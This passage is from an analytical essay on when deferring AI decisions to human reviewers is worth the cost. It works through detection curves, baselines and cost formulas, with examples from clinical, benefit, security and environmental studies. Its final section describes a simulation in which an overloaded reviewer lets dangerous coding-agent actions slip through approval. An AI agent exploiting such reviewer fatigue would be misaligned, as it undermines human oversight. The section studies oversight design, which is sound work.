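The estimate for a perfect reviewer is twice the estimate for the falling curve. The estimates for the three imperfect curves are closer together. With H = 100c, deferring all 2,000 drafts in the two bands is worthwhile under every curve. But the clinic can also defer only one band, and with that option the curves lead to different choices.

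| Detection curve | Net value, medium | Net value, high | Net value, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | +2,700 | +6,500 | +9,200 |
| Flat | +900 | +3,500 | +4,400 |
| Rising | −300 | +5,500 | +5,200 |
| Falling | +2,100 | +1,500 | +3,600 |

Under the rising curve, reviewing the medium band prevents 1,200 units of harm but costs 1,500, a net loss of 300, so the clinic should defer only the high band. Under the falling curve, the same 1,500 reviews prevent 3,600 units of harm, a net gain of 2,100, so the clinic should defer both bands.

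One of the two possible mistakes loses much more value than the other. A clinic that assumes a flat curve will defer both bands, which wastes 300 units if the true curve is the rising one. If the clinic instead assumes the rising curve, it will not defer the medium band, and it will lose 2,100 units if the true curve is the falling one, more than half of what deferral could have achieved.

Deferring the low band is not worthwhile under any of the curves. A perfect reviewer would catch 28 more unsafe drafts there, a benefit of 2,800 units, but the reviews would use 8,000 units. Even perfect review of that band would be worthwhile only if preventing one miss were worth more than 285 reviews.

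Most of the loss from false alarms would fall on the medium band, which contains 1,440 safe drafts, compared with 400 in the high band. If reviewers wrongly stopped an extra 10% of safe drafts, at 3 units each, the medium band would lose 432 units and the high band 120. Under the flat curve, the value of deferring the medium band would fall from 900 units to 468.

### For a fixed queue, only the average matters

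The shape of the curve changed the best policy in this example, but it has no effect on the harm prevented once the queue is fixed and the average detection rate is known. To see why, let U be the expected number of unsafe cases in the queue, which is the sum of p(s) over its cases. The average detection rate over those unsafe cases is:

d̄ = Σ p(s) d(s) / U

Define average baseline detection, b̄, in the same way. The harm prevented is then:

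Σ H p(s)(d(s) − b(s)) = H U (d̄ − b̄)

The right side of the equation depends on the detection curve only through d̄, so any two curves with the same average over the unsafe cases in a queue prevent the same amount of harm there. Likewise, the loss from false alarms depends only on the average of f(s) over the safe cases. The first result assumes that every miss does the same harm. If some misses are worse than others, the average must weight each unsafe case by the harm of missing it.

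The rising and falling curves gave different totals, 72 and 56, because their averages differ. The high band has more unsafe drafts, so the rising curve averages 75% and the falling one 65%. It is easy to adjust them so that both average 70%:

| Detection curve | Detection, medium | Detection, high | Total additional caught | Net value, medium band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% | 70% | 64 | +900 |
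| Rising, adjusted | 45% | 85% | 64 | −600 |
| Falling, adjusted | 95% | 55% | 64 | +2,400 |

An audit that reported only the total could not distinguish these three reviewers. That would not matter to a clinic that had to keep its present queue. But a clinic deciding whether to raise its threshold, and so stop reviewing the medium band, would need the detection rate in that band.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves a similar result for accuracy, that whether reviewing a fixed queue improves accuracy depends only on whether the reviewer is more accurate than the model on average in that queue. The 93.05% figure for the river model therefore applies to one queue, and a different threshold would give a different figure.

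The average can also mislead if it comes from a different mix of cases. Suppose the clinic tests its nurses by planting unsafe drafts in the queue, with three in the medium band for every one in the high band, to match the ratio of all drafts in the two bands. Nurses with the original rising curve would detect 60% of the planted errors, and nurses with the falling curve would detect 80%. But the first group detects 75% of the real unsafe drafts and the second detects 65%, because most of the real errors are in the high band. The clinic would predict 48 additional catches from the first group and 80 from the second, when the true figures are 72 and 56.

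Even with a flat curve, the assumed detection rate can change how many cases go to review, and whether that number rises or falls depends on the clinic's objective. In the river study, the rule that minimised cost sent 44.0% of days to review when the reviewer was 100% accurate, but only 36.8% when accuracy fell to 70%. Chatrath and colleagues instead required their clinical-audit systems to meet a reliability target. When they lowered the assumed success rate of review from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to review rose by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. A weaker reviewer contributes less to the target, so the system can accept fewer automatic answers. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to review.

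### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

Reviewers often have time for only some of the cases worth reviewing. Most systems then start with the highest risk scores. The net-value formula suggests starting with the highest v(s) instead, and the river study proves that this is optimal, assuming that reviewing one case does not affect the value of reviewing another. If there is time for k reviews, the lowest total cost comes from reviewing the k cases with the largest expected savings, stopping early if no remaining case has positive expected savings.

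The two orders agree if lift, harm and the additional false-alarm rate are the same for all cases, because v(s) then rises with p(s). They can also agree when lift varies. In the three-band example, the high band is five times as risky as the medium band, so the medium band should come first only if its lift is more than five times as large. Under the original falling curve, 100 reviews catch 4 additional unsafe drafts in the high band and 2.4 in the medium band. Detection in the high band would have to fall from 50% to below 42% for the order to change. Ranking cases by risk is therefore reasonable when risk differs widely between them and lift does not.

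A case's risk is a poor guide to the value of reviewing it when something else already stops the riskiest cases. In the system that Muric and Minton assume, reviewing a case with p = 0.95 achieves less than reviewing one with p = 0.30, because the software already treats the riskier case as positive.

Differences in harm can also reverse the order. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a review rule for software that reads invoices, bank statements and similar documents. Suppose the software has a probability q of reading a field correctly, an error costs L, a review costs c, and a field is still wrong after review with probability r. Accepting the field costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is the cheaper option if and only if:

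q < 1 − r − c/L

For example, suppose r is 0.01 and a review costs 1 unit. If a wrong invoice total costs 100 units, the software should send totals to a reviewer whenever its confidence is below 98%. If a wrong item description costs 5 units, the threshold is 79%. The software would then send a total with 95% confidence to review but not a description with 85% confidence, even though the description is three times as likely to be wrong.

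Lonkar's rule is a mathematical result, and the paper does not test it on data. If r, the error rate after review, is the same for every field and reviewers introduce no new errors, the rule also implicitly assumes a steeply rising detection curve. The share of errors that reviewers catch is then 1 − r/(1 − q). With r = 0.01, they catch 50% of the errors when 2% of fields are wrong, 80% when 5% are wrong and 95% when 20% are wrong.

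Ranking cases by the difference between human and machine error goes back to *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), in which Raghu, Blumer and colleagues studied photographs of the retina that doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy. For each image, they calculated a triage score, the probability that a doctor would be wrong minus the probability that the algorithm would be. The images with the highest scores went to the algorithm and the rest to doctors. If all errors are equally bad and review is free, this score is v(s) with the sign reversed.

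Doctors working alone were wrong on about 5.5% of images and the algorithm on about 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, even though doctors were more likely to be right than the algorithm on only about 5% of images. Errors fell partly because the algorithm took the easy images, which left time for several doctors to look at each of the others.

Raghu and colleagues also tried ranking images by the algorithm's uncertainty alone, which requires no information about doctors. This did better than doctors alone or the algorithm alone, but worse than predicting both kinds of error. Ranking by the true difference in error did better still, so the main limitation was how well they could predict who would be wrong on a given image.

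An estimator that predicts the model's errors better can still produce a more costly review queue. In the river study, a learned estimator ranked the model's errors slightly better than a simple rule based on the model's confidence, with an AUROC of 0.889 compared with 0.869. But the learned estimator cost 0.567 review units per day and the simple rule 0.416, because the estimator sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. At these costs, a "cool" day should be reviewed only if its risk is above 1%, and there were only about 100 errors from which to learn such small risks. Another rule sent 93% of the model's errors to review, the highest share of any, but it also sent three-quarters of all days to review and cost 1.244 units per day, more than reviewing every day.

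### Two tests of benefit ranking

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of ranking on answers written by language models. It defines review value as the risk that an answer is wrong, multiplied by how easily a reviewer could repair it and by the impact of the error, then divided by the cost of review. Ease of repair corresponds to lift here, and ranges from 1.00 for a wrong number that the source table directly contradicts to 0.09 for a claim that overstates the scope of the evidence. Dividing by cost is useful when some reviews take longer than others and time is short, but unlike subtracting cost, it doesn't show when a review is not worth doing.

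The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half were wrong, and there was time to review 144.

| Result | Ranking by risk | Ranking by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers reviewed | about 142 | 144 |
| Repairable wrong answers reviewed | about 43 | about 102 |
| Wrong answers still exposed after repair | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Exposure weighted by severity, before repair | 54.9% | 66.8% |

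Both queues consisted almost entirely of wrong answers, so ranking by risk was finding errors, but the queues contained different ones. Ranking by review value selected 93% of the wrong numbers and none of the overstated claims. In a separate comparison, both queues used the same risk scores, but one multiplied them by ease of repair. This reduced the share of wrong answers still exposed from 76.7% to 60.0%, so the improvement didn't depend on better error detection.

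How much this matters depends on what a reviewer can do with a wrong answer. Park and colleagues give credit only for a correction that follows directly from the evidence, and none for withholding the answer. In the clinic, a nurse who stops the ibuprofen reply has protected the patient even if someone else has to write the correct one. If reviewers could recognise and withhold every wrong answer they saw, the two queues would stop almost the same number of errors, and ranking by risk would do better when errors are weighted by severity.

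The repair scores are also assumptions, set by hand for each type of error, and no human reviewers took part in the main test. When the researchers raised the inputs to these scores by 0.2, ranking by review value lost its advantage and left 88.8% of wrong answers exposed, compared with 88.1% under risk ranking. With random changes of up to 0.3 in either direction, ranking by review value still did better in 84% of trials.

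*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) used the judgements of real radiologists. Its system combines the reviewer's reading with the model's estimate, rather than replacing the model's decision with the reading, and then chooses the best action. A reading therefore has value only if it changes the action. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% chance of having a condition, and the radiologist's reading raises this to 40%. The patient now gets treatment if doctors treat anyone above 17%, but nothing changes if they treat only above 50%, even though the reading provided a lot of information.

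The researchers proved that the expected value of consulting a reviewer equals the expected loss from sticking with the model's original action after seeing the reviewer's opinion. They estimated this value for five radiologists and five chest conditions on 500 X-rays. In each test, they used one radiologist as the reviewer and treated the majority view of the other four as the correct answer. The table shows the gain per 100 reviews when there was time to review 10% of the images. When all errors are weighted equally, a gain of one point means one more correct decision per 100 reviews.

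| How the system chose images for review | Equal costs | Misses 5 times as costly | False alarms 5 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of review | 88.3 | 99.9 | 2.5 |
| Closeness to the treatment threshold | 74.3 | 96.5 | 3.1 |
| Model's uncertainty | 74.3 | 76.8 | 0.0 |
| Information the radiologist would add | 45.5 | 61.0 | 0.0 |
| Random choice | 39.2 | 53.4 | 0.7 |

When misses and false alarms were equally bad, choosing images by expected benefit was clearly the best method, while choosing those on which the radiologist would add the most information was only slightly better than choosing at random. When misses were worse, expected benefit barely beat closeness to the treatment threshold, which requires no data about radiologists. When false alarms were worse, review was almost worthless however the system chose the images, because treatment then required a probability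 above 83%, which few readings could produce. Among the images where the radiologist disagreed most strongly with the model, 97.4% had an estimated value of zero.

The large gains in the other two columns partly reflect a weak model. Even random reviews corrected a net 39 decisions per 100 when costs were equal, so the model alone must have been wrong on at least 39% of images. Shah and colleagues also assume that the system combines the two opinions well and that staff follow the result.

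### When benefit is hard to estimate

Public programmes face the same choice when they decide whom to help with a limited budget. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares targeting by risk with targeting by benefit, using data from five randomised trials. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a treatment for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained.

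Targeting by benefit was substantially better when the researchers gave their model part of the outcomes in advance, which made its estimates of benefit accurate. It remained better even when they biased those estimates or gave extra weight to helping people at high risk. But the information actually available in most of the trials was not enough to estimate individual benefits accurately. A clinic that wants to rank drafts by v(s) has a similar problem, because it usually has better data on risk than on lift. If its estimates of lift are mostly noise, ranking by risk may work better.

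An agency may also prefer to rank by risk for reasons other than efficiency. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a model that predicted how long people would claim unemployment insurance. The model was more accurate than earlier ones in other states, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much claimants benefited from the services on offer. Prioritizing those who would benefit most would use the money more efficiently, but the paper notes there can be strong moral reasons to put the people at highest risk first.

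## When reviewers do no better than baseline

Suppose the clinic's nurses catch 30% of the unsafe drafts in the review queue, and other checks would have caught 30% of them anyway. If the nurses also stop the same share of safe drafts as those checks do, two of the three terms in the net-value formula vanish:

v(s) = −c

Each review adds a burden c and prevents no additional harm. In the three-band clinic, the nurses would read 2,000 drafts and stop 48 of the 160 unsafe ones, the same number the clinic would have caught without them. Deferral would therefore leave the clinic worse off by the burden of 2,000 reviews.

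A better risk score would reduce the number of wasted reviews, but it wouldn't make patients safer. If a new model ranked the drafts perfectly, the clinic could defer only the 200 unsafe ones, so the nurses would do 200 reviews instead of 2,000. They would stop 60 of the unsafe drafts, but the other checks would stop 60 without them.

A queue can still be useful when reviewers' average lift is zero. If the nurses detect 20% of unsafe drafts in the medium band and 36% in the high band, their average is still 30%. Deferring both bands then prevents no harm, but deferring only the high band catches six more unsafe drafts. If avoiding one miss is worth 100 reviews, catching those six is worth 600 reviews and takes 500.

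A reviewer can also know a great deal and still have no lift if the best action is the same whatever they report. In one simulation by Shah and colleagues, a cautious action was always best, so the reviewers' opinions had no decision value in any case. Yet those opinions improved the model's predictions more than opinions did in a comparison simulation, where they changed the best action in 38% of cases. Similarly, if a clinic's pharmacist already phoned every patient on warfarin before any advice about medicines went out, a nurse could spot the ibuprofen error every time without preventing any harm.

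### Four baselines for the same queue

Evaluators use "baseline" for at least four different alternatives to deferral, and the same reviewer can look valuable against one and harmful against another. The table uses the three-band clinic. In both deferred bands, nurses detect 70% of unsafe drafts and wrongly stop 10% of safe ones. A miss counts as 100 units of loss, a false alarm as 3 and a review as 1.

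| Baseline | What happens without deferral | Net value of deferral |
|---|---|---|
| The model's automatic decision | The software sends all 2,000 drafts, and nobody checks them later | +8,648 |
| The existing human workflow | Other staff catch 30% of the unsafe drafts | +3,848 |
| An automatic threshold set for the costs | The software stops all 2,000 drafts | −1,832 |
| The same reviewers with random cases | The nurses read 2,000 drafts drawn from all 10,000, and other staff catch 30% of the unsafe drafts among the rest | +4,836 |

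The figure is negative because stopping drafts automatically, which needs no reviewer, costs less than deferring them. Sending a draft with risk p costs 100p on average, and stopping it costs 3(1 − p), so stopping costs less whenever p is above 3/103, or about 2.9%. The medium band, at 4%, and the high band, at 20%, are both above this threshold. If the software stops every draft in both bands, clinicians must write replies to replace 1,840 drafts that were already fine, at a cost of 5,520 units. Deferral to the nurses costs 7,352 units, mostly because they miss 48 unsafe drafts. The nurses would have to detect more than about 81% of unsafe drafts to do better than automatic stopping.

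*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compares deferral with both kinds of automation on 15 datasets, including credit default and truck failures. Its system defers a case when a statistical test does not narrow the options to one answer. With a miss costing 10 units, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5, the paper reports an average cost per case of 0.313 for deferral, 0.682 for the models' default decisions and 0.510 for a cost-based threshold. Deferral therefore saves 54% compared with the default decisions and 39% compared with the threshold. The paper also reports that savings persist only if reviewers are wrong in fewer than 18% of cases.

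Even the smaller saving is doubtful. A summary table in the same paper lists an average cost of 0.340 for the cost-based threshold and shows that deferral sends 71.9% of cases to review. At 0.5 units per review, the reviews alone would cost an average of 0.36 per case, which is more than the threshold's total.

The existing workflow is the right baseline for an organisation that wants to add a review to what its staff already do. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates such a review for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the American food-benefit scheme. A caseworker decides how much a household should receive, and an experienced colleague then checks some cases before the state pays. The errors in the simulation come from audits of benefits that states had already issued, so the existing workflow had missed them all. Baseline detection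 is therefore zero, and every correction by the reviewer counts as lift. The same data could not show what would happen if a state replaced its caseworkers with software and a reviewer, because they do not record the errors that caseworkers now prevent.

Comparing the queue with random cases tests the risk score more than the reviewer. The nurses in the example have a flat detection curve, so they are as likely to recognise an unsafe draft from the queue as one drawn at random. Deferral still gains 4,836 units over random review, because the queue holds 160 unsafe drafts and a random set of the same size holds about 40. Almost all of this gain is the harm from one miss multiplied by the nurses' lift over the existing workflow and by the 120 additional unsafe drafts they see. If that lift were zero, showing them the additional unsafe drafts would add no value.

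This advantage also shrinks as reviewers take on more cases. For the radiologists in Shah and colleagues' study, with all errors weighted equally, choosing images by expected benefit gained 2.5 times as much as choosing at random when they could review 5% of the images. The ratio fell to 1.6 when they could review half, and it would be 1 if they reviewed all of them. The comparison also assumes that reviewers perform equally well whether cases are chosen by expected benefit or at random, but participants in a user study in *Too Much of the Same* (2026) were less accurate on whichever class made up most of their assigned cases.

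### Cases that the system would stop anyway

Many systems already block their highest-scoring cases. Baseline detection is then 1, and so is the baseline false-alarm rate, which changes the value of reviewing such a case to:

v(s) = F(1 − p(s))(1 − f(s)) − H p(s)(1 − d(s)) − c

As on the river model's "warm" days, the reviewer can help only by releasing safe cases.

For instance, suppose a bank would automatically decline an account application with a 60% chance of being fraudulent, but an analyst reviews it first. The analyst detects 95% of such frauds and wrongly refuses 10% of honest applicants. If a review costs 1 unit, a missed fraud 100 and a wrongly refused customer 3, reviewing the application costs the bank an average of about 2.9 units more than declining it automatically. Even a perfect analyst would save only 0.2 units. But if wrongly refusing a customer costs 50 units, the same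 imperfect analyst saves 14 units.

Reviewing blocked cases works like an appeals process, and its value comes mainly from preventing the harm that wrongful refusals would cause. An evaluator who measures a fraud analyst's benefit by the number of frauds stopped will credit the analyst with frauds that the software would have stopped alone.

### Reviewers who are less accurate than the model

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* has the fullest comparison of review with automation, using its simulated reviewers of river temperatures. Its deferral system, EcoTrust, estimates for each day the probability r that the model's decision is wrong. It also uses the model's probability p that the day is warm and the reviewer's accuracy a. It defers a day if and only if:

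r × (cost of that error) > c + (1 − a)(H p + F(1 − p))

The left side is the expected cost of keeping the model's decision. An error would be a miss if the model called the day cool, and a false alarm if it called the day warm. The right side is the cost of a review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. Deferring one day does not affect any other, so the rule minimises the total expected cost by choosing the option with the lower expected cost each day. This result requires accurate values of r and p, and reviewers who err equally often on warm and cool days.

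The break-even accuracy of 93.05% comes from a second proof. Outside the queue nothing changes. Inside it, the reviewer's accuracy a replaces the model's accuracy on the same days, so overall accuracy changes by:

(share of days deferred) × (a − model's accuracy on the deferred days)

With 44.0% of days deferred, the formula predicts that accuracy will fall by 1.3 percentage points if the reviewer is right 90% of the time and rise by 0.9 points if the reviewer is right 95% of the time. The simulated accuracies of 91.3% and 93.6%, compared with 92.7% without review, closely match these predictions.

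The model's own accuracy is a modest standard here. A regression using only the calendar month was right on 94.1% of days, more than the model and the 95% reviewer achieved together.

### Why a less accurate reviewer can still reduce costs

The results change under the study's costs of 100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. With a perfect reviewer, EcoTrust costs 0.567 per day, 78.4% less than plain automation, so automation must cost about 2.6. With a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, deferral costs 1.994 if the rule still assumes perfection and 1.563 if it allows for reviewer error. Both are well below 2.6, even though this reviewer is far less accurate than the model.

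The reported costs and accuracies together imply that, of about 532 deferred days, roughly 43 were warm and 489 were cool.

| | Warm days recognised | Cool days wrongly flagged | Share of days judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13 of 43 | 7 of 489 | 93% |
| Reviewer right 70% of the time | 30 of 43 | 147 of 489 | 70% |

The model is accurate on these days because it classifies nearly all of them as cool, and nearly all of them are. But it detects only about 30% of the warm ones. The reviewer makes four times as many mistakes as the model, but its detection rate is 40 percentage points higher. Preventing 17 misses saves 1,700 units, while the additional false alarms cost 420 and the reviews 532.

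Yet the model could have avoided most of those misses without any reviewer. Setting an automatic threshold to suit the costs lowers the cost of plain automation from 2.6 to 0.596 units per day. That is little more than a third of the cost of deferring to the 70% reviewer, even when the deferral rule allows for the reviewer's errors. With a perfect reviewer, EcoTrust's cost is only 5% lower than the threshold's, while the cost of a simpler rule based on the model's confidence is 30% lower.

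For EcoTrust's original queue, the cost of deferral rises linearly as the reviewer's accuracy falls, so the reported figures can also be used to calculate break-even accuracies for cost.

| What deferral has to improve on | Result without review | Break-even reviewer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of plain automation | 92.7% | 93.05% |
| Cost of plain automation | about 2.6 per day | about 57% |
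| Cost of the automatic threshold | 0.596 per day | about 99.4% |

With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, this system is less accurate than plain automation but much cheaper. It is still more expensive than a threshold that needs no reviewer.

The threshold does so well because a false alarm costs only 3 units. If there is a 10% chance that a day is warm, sending no warning costs 10 units on average and sending one costs 2.7. Review by the 70% reviewer costs 4.8, since that reviewer would wrongly cancel 30% of the necessary warnings. With accurate probabilities, review is the cheapest of the three options only in these ranges:

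| Reviewer accuracy | Chance of a warm day at which review is cheapest |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% to 67% |
| 95% | 1.2% to 24% |
| 90% | 1.4% to 13% |
| 70% | 2.7% to 3.4% |

Sending no warning costs less than review below each range, and sending one automatically costs less above it. If the reviewer is right less than about 67% of the time, review is never the cheapest option. EcoTrust's rule doesn't account for this because it compares review only with the model's own decision, which is to warn when the chance of a warm day is above 50%. With the 70% reviewer, it therefore defers many days on which an automatic warning would cost less.

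Automatic action is less attractive when a false alarm does serious harm. A state that withheld food benefits from every household with a high risk score would avoid many payment errors, but families entitled to the money would go without it.

The model's advantage over reviewers can also disappear in a new setting. When the researchers applied the river model to ten other stations without retraining it, it was wrong on between 33.6% and 82.8% of days. A reviewer checking every day would need to be right only 17% to 66% of the time to improve accuracy. A separate check in EcoTrust flagged every day as unlike the training data and sent it to review, at a cost of 1 unit per day with a perfect reviewer. This was the lowest-cost policy at eight of the ten stations. But when the reviewer was 95% accurate and had to review exactly half of the days, EcoTrust cost 1.773, only 5% less than automation.

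### Reviewers who can only correct errors

Reviewers can turn a correct decision into a wrong one, but many simulations do not allow for this. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts whether intensive-care patients will stay longer than 72 hours. The paper's rule for deferring predictions combines the model's confidence with scores for the quality of its explanation and for agreement with guidelines. The rule made the same decision as a plain confidence threshold in 99.4% of cases.

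The model was wrong about 222 of 1,000 patients. The rule deferred 235 predictions, of which 81 were wrong and 154 were right. Yu and colleagues assume that reviewers correct a fixed share of the deferred errors, which they vary from 50% to 100%. At 80%, the number of errors left is:

222 − 0.8 × 81 = 157.2

This is exactly the figure the paper reports, so the simulated reviewers never change any of the 154 correct predictions to wrong ones. The benefit is 81 times the assumed correction rate, and since that rate cannot be negative, the benefit cannot be either. The simulation can therefore estimate how large the benefit might be, but cannot test whether review helps.

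The last column below includes the missing errors. In it, reviewers are right equally often on both kinds of deferred prediction, as in the river simulation.

| Reviewer's success rate | Errors left if reviewers only correct | Errors left if reviewers can also introduce errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 141.0 | 141.0 |
| 80% | 157.2 | 188.0 |
| 65.5% | 168.9 | 222.0 |
| 50% | 181.5 | 258.5 |

The prediction is a yes-or-no question, so a reviewer with a 50% success rate could be tossing a coin. Such a reviewer removes about 40 errors under the correction-only assumption, but adds about 36 overall if they can also change correct predictions to wrong ones. To break even, the reviewer must match the model's accuracy on the deferred cases, which is 65.5% (154 out of 235).

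Yu and colleagues also compare their rule with random deferral, which leaves 180.4 errors when reviewers correct 80% of those they see. The rule does better because its queue contains 29 more errors than a random one. In the model where reviewers can also introduce errors, the rule leaves 29 fewer errors than random deferral, whatever the reviewer's accuracy. Beating random deferral therefore does not show whether the reviewers are useful. With the coin-tossing reviewer, the rule still leaves 29 fewer errors than random deferral, but more than no review at all.

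The correction-only assumption distorts the result more when more of the deferred decisions were already correct. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) assumes that review corrects 70% of errors, a rate it labels as hypothetical and not validated by clinicians. The system deferred about 1,385 predictions, and the estimate of 603 corrections implies that about 861 of them were wrong. If reviewers also made 30% of the 524 correct predictions wrong, they would add 157 errors and reduce the net benefit by about a quarter, to 446. In the intensive-care example, where two-thirds of the deferred predictions were already right, the benefit halves if reviewers correct 80% of the errors but make 20% of the correct predictions wrong.

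In Chohlas-Wood's food-benefit simulation, too, reviewers can correct payment errors but never create them. The simulation compares using a risk score to choose cases for reviewers to search with using a language model to flag specific discrepancies in the documents. Searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting all the errors there. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, and the reviewer corrects a real error 80% of the time. Checking a false flag also takes time, so review can cost more than it saves.

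Under these assumptions, review guided by risk scores alone costs about seven times as much as review that combines them with AI flags. The assumption that reviewers only correct errors, and never introduce them, probably doesn't explain this gap. Out of 100 flags, 80 are real and reviewers correct 64 of them, so even if they wrongly changed the payment after all 20 false flags, they would still correct more errors than they introduced. A reviewer guided only by a risk score may spend much of the time on parts of the case that contain no error, with more chances to change something correct, so allowing for such mistakes could widen the gap. The assumed 80% detection rate of the AI flags matters more because, as Chohlas-Wood notes, the ability of generative AI to find these errors is largely unproven.

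Experiments with AI reviewers show that rejecting correct answers can cancel the benefit of detecting errors well. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), language models reviewed answers, and the model that wrote each rejected answer then revised it. Models reviewing their own answers detected the most errors, but they also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant improvement in accuracy.

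The self-reviewers did little damage because the answering model usually repeated its correct answer after they wrongly rejected it. It did so in 15 of 18 cases and switched to a wrong answer in the other three. A deferral system in which the reviewer's decision is final lacks this protection.

### Why a 70% reviewer helps with security events

*Majority Voting Versus Learned-Threshold Score Aggregation for Verifying IoT Security Events* (Ortiz-Garces, Molina-Granja and colleagues, 2026) simulates reviewers who can both miss attacks and raise false alarms, and finds that even one who is right 70% of the time helps slightly. The study used seven attack detectors, each trained on data from a different connected device, such as a refrigerator, a thermostat or a garage door. All seven voted on every event, and the system deferred events whose combined score was close to the alert threshold.

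The researchers measured how many attacks the whole system would catch out of those that each device's own detector missed. They also reported the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect decisions.

| Reviewer | Events deferred | Share of those misses avoided | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.6% | 0.542 |
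| Right 70% of the time | 12.9% | 68.1% | 0.563 |
| Right 90% of the time | 12.9% | 72.8% | 0.617 |
| Perfect | 12.9% | 75.2% | 0.644 |
| Right 70% of the time | 37.4% | 69.3% | 0.569 |

The 70% reviewer helps because the detectors did even worse on the events they deferred. The difference between the results with a perfect reviewer and with the 70% reviewer shows how many attacks were in the queue, and the difference between a perfect reviewer and no reviewer shows how many of those attacks the detectors had missed. These differences imply that the detectors recognised about 68% of the attacks in the smaller queue. They also wrongly flagged roughly 44% of its harmless events, compared with 30% for the reviewer. The reviewer therefore improves the detection rate in that queue by only about two percentage points, and most of the improvement in the correlation comes from fewer false alarms.

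Overall, the detectors were right on about 63% of the deferred events, compared with 93% for the river model. The security system defers only events on which its detectors are nearly undecided, and each detector mostly judges devices of a type it was not trained on. Because missing a warm day is so serious, EcoTrust defers any "cool" day with more than a 1% chance of being warm. As a result, the model has judged most of the days in its queue correctly.

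Ortiz-Garces and colleagues do not account for the work of reviewing, which makes the weak reviewer look better than it would in practice. In their test of 28,000 events, the 70% reviewer would examine about 3,600, prevent about 220 false alarms and catch some 40 additional attacks, or roughly one for every 80 or 90 reviews. Attacks also made up 60% of the test events, compared with 13% to 22% of the devices' full records, so in ordinary use the same number of reviews would probably catch fewer attacks.

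## How deferral itself changes detection

A deferral rule determines how many cases reviewers read, how many of those cases are unsafe, and often what the screen shows beside each one. All three can affect how well reviewers detect unsafe cases. If a clinic tests its nurses on a short batch of drafts without showing risk scores, the resulting detection curve may not hold for the real queue.

The calculations so far kept the curve fixed while the threshold moved. In the three-band clinic with a flat detection rate of 70%, deferring only the high band is worth 3,500 units and deferring both bands is worth 4,400. That comparison assumes that nurses who read 2,000 drafts do as well as nurses who read 500. If the longer queue lowers their detection to 60%, deferring both bands is worth only 2,800. Deferring the medium band still gains 300 units on its own drafts, but the high band loses 1,000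 because the nurses miss ten more unsafe drafts there. The clinic would do better to defer the high band alone whenever the longer queue pushes detection below about 64%.

Ranking cases by v(s) has the same problem. If reviewers get tired, each review makes later ones less valuable, so the proof that this ranking is optimal no longer holds.

### Workload and fatigue

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who tires while approving the actions of a coding agent. The test set has 125 actions, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, and Turan judged 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules and a language model score the actions, and those above a threshold go to the reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's reliability is:

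r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches the capacity C. Each further review lowers reliability by 0.02, to a minimum of 0.2. With C = 25, reliability is 0.9 after 30 reviews, 0.5 after 50, and 0.2 from the 65th review on.

| Capacity, C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through at full escalation |
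|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At low escalation rates, most of the dangerous actions that get through never reach the reviewer, while at high rates they reach a reviewer too tired to notice them. The share that gets through therefore falls and then rises as escalation increases, with its lowest point below full escalation. Turan states that this U shape follows from the assumed fatigue and that no people took part. The percentages are probably optimistic, since real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

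Fatigue alone doesn't produce the U-shape, however. Even the most tired reviewer in this model catches 20% of the dangerous actions, which is better than letting them all run. Extra reviews do harm only by pushing other dangerous actions further down the fatigue curve. If dangerous actions occur evenly through the queue, the number caught is the number in the queue multiplied by the reviewer's average reliability, r̄. Adding a few more actions then increases the catch only if:

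(danger rate of the added actions) / (danger rate of the queue) > 1 − r_last / r̄

Here r_last is the reliability at the end of the queue. With C = 25 and 80 actions in the queue, r̄ is about 0.65 and r_last is 0.2, so the added actions must be at least 69% as likely to be dangerous as those already there. If the risk score were no better than chance, both groups would be equally likely to be dangerous, and escalating everything would be best. With a good score, escalating too many actions is harmful because the last ones added are mostly safe.

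The model also includes only one reviewer, who takes no breaks. Five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could check all 125 actions without loss of reliability, so the best escalation rate depends on staffing as well as on the score.

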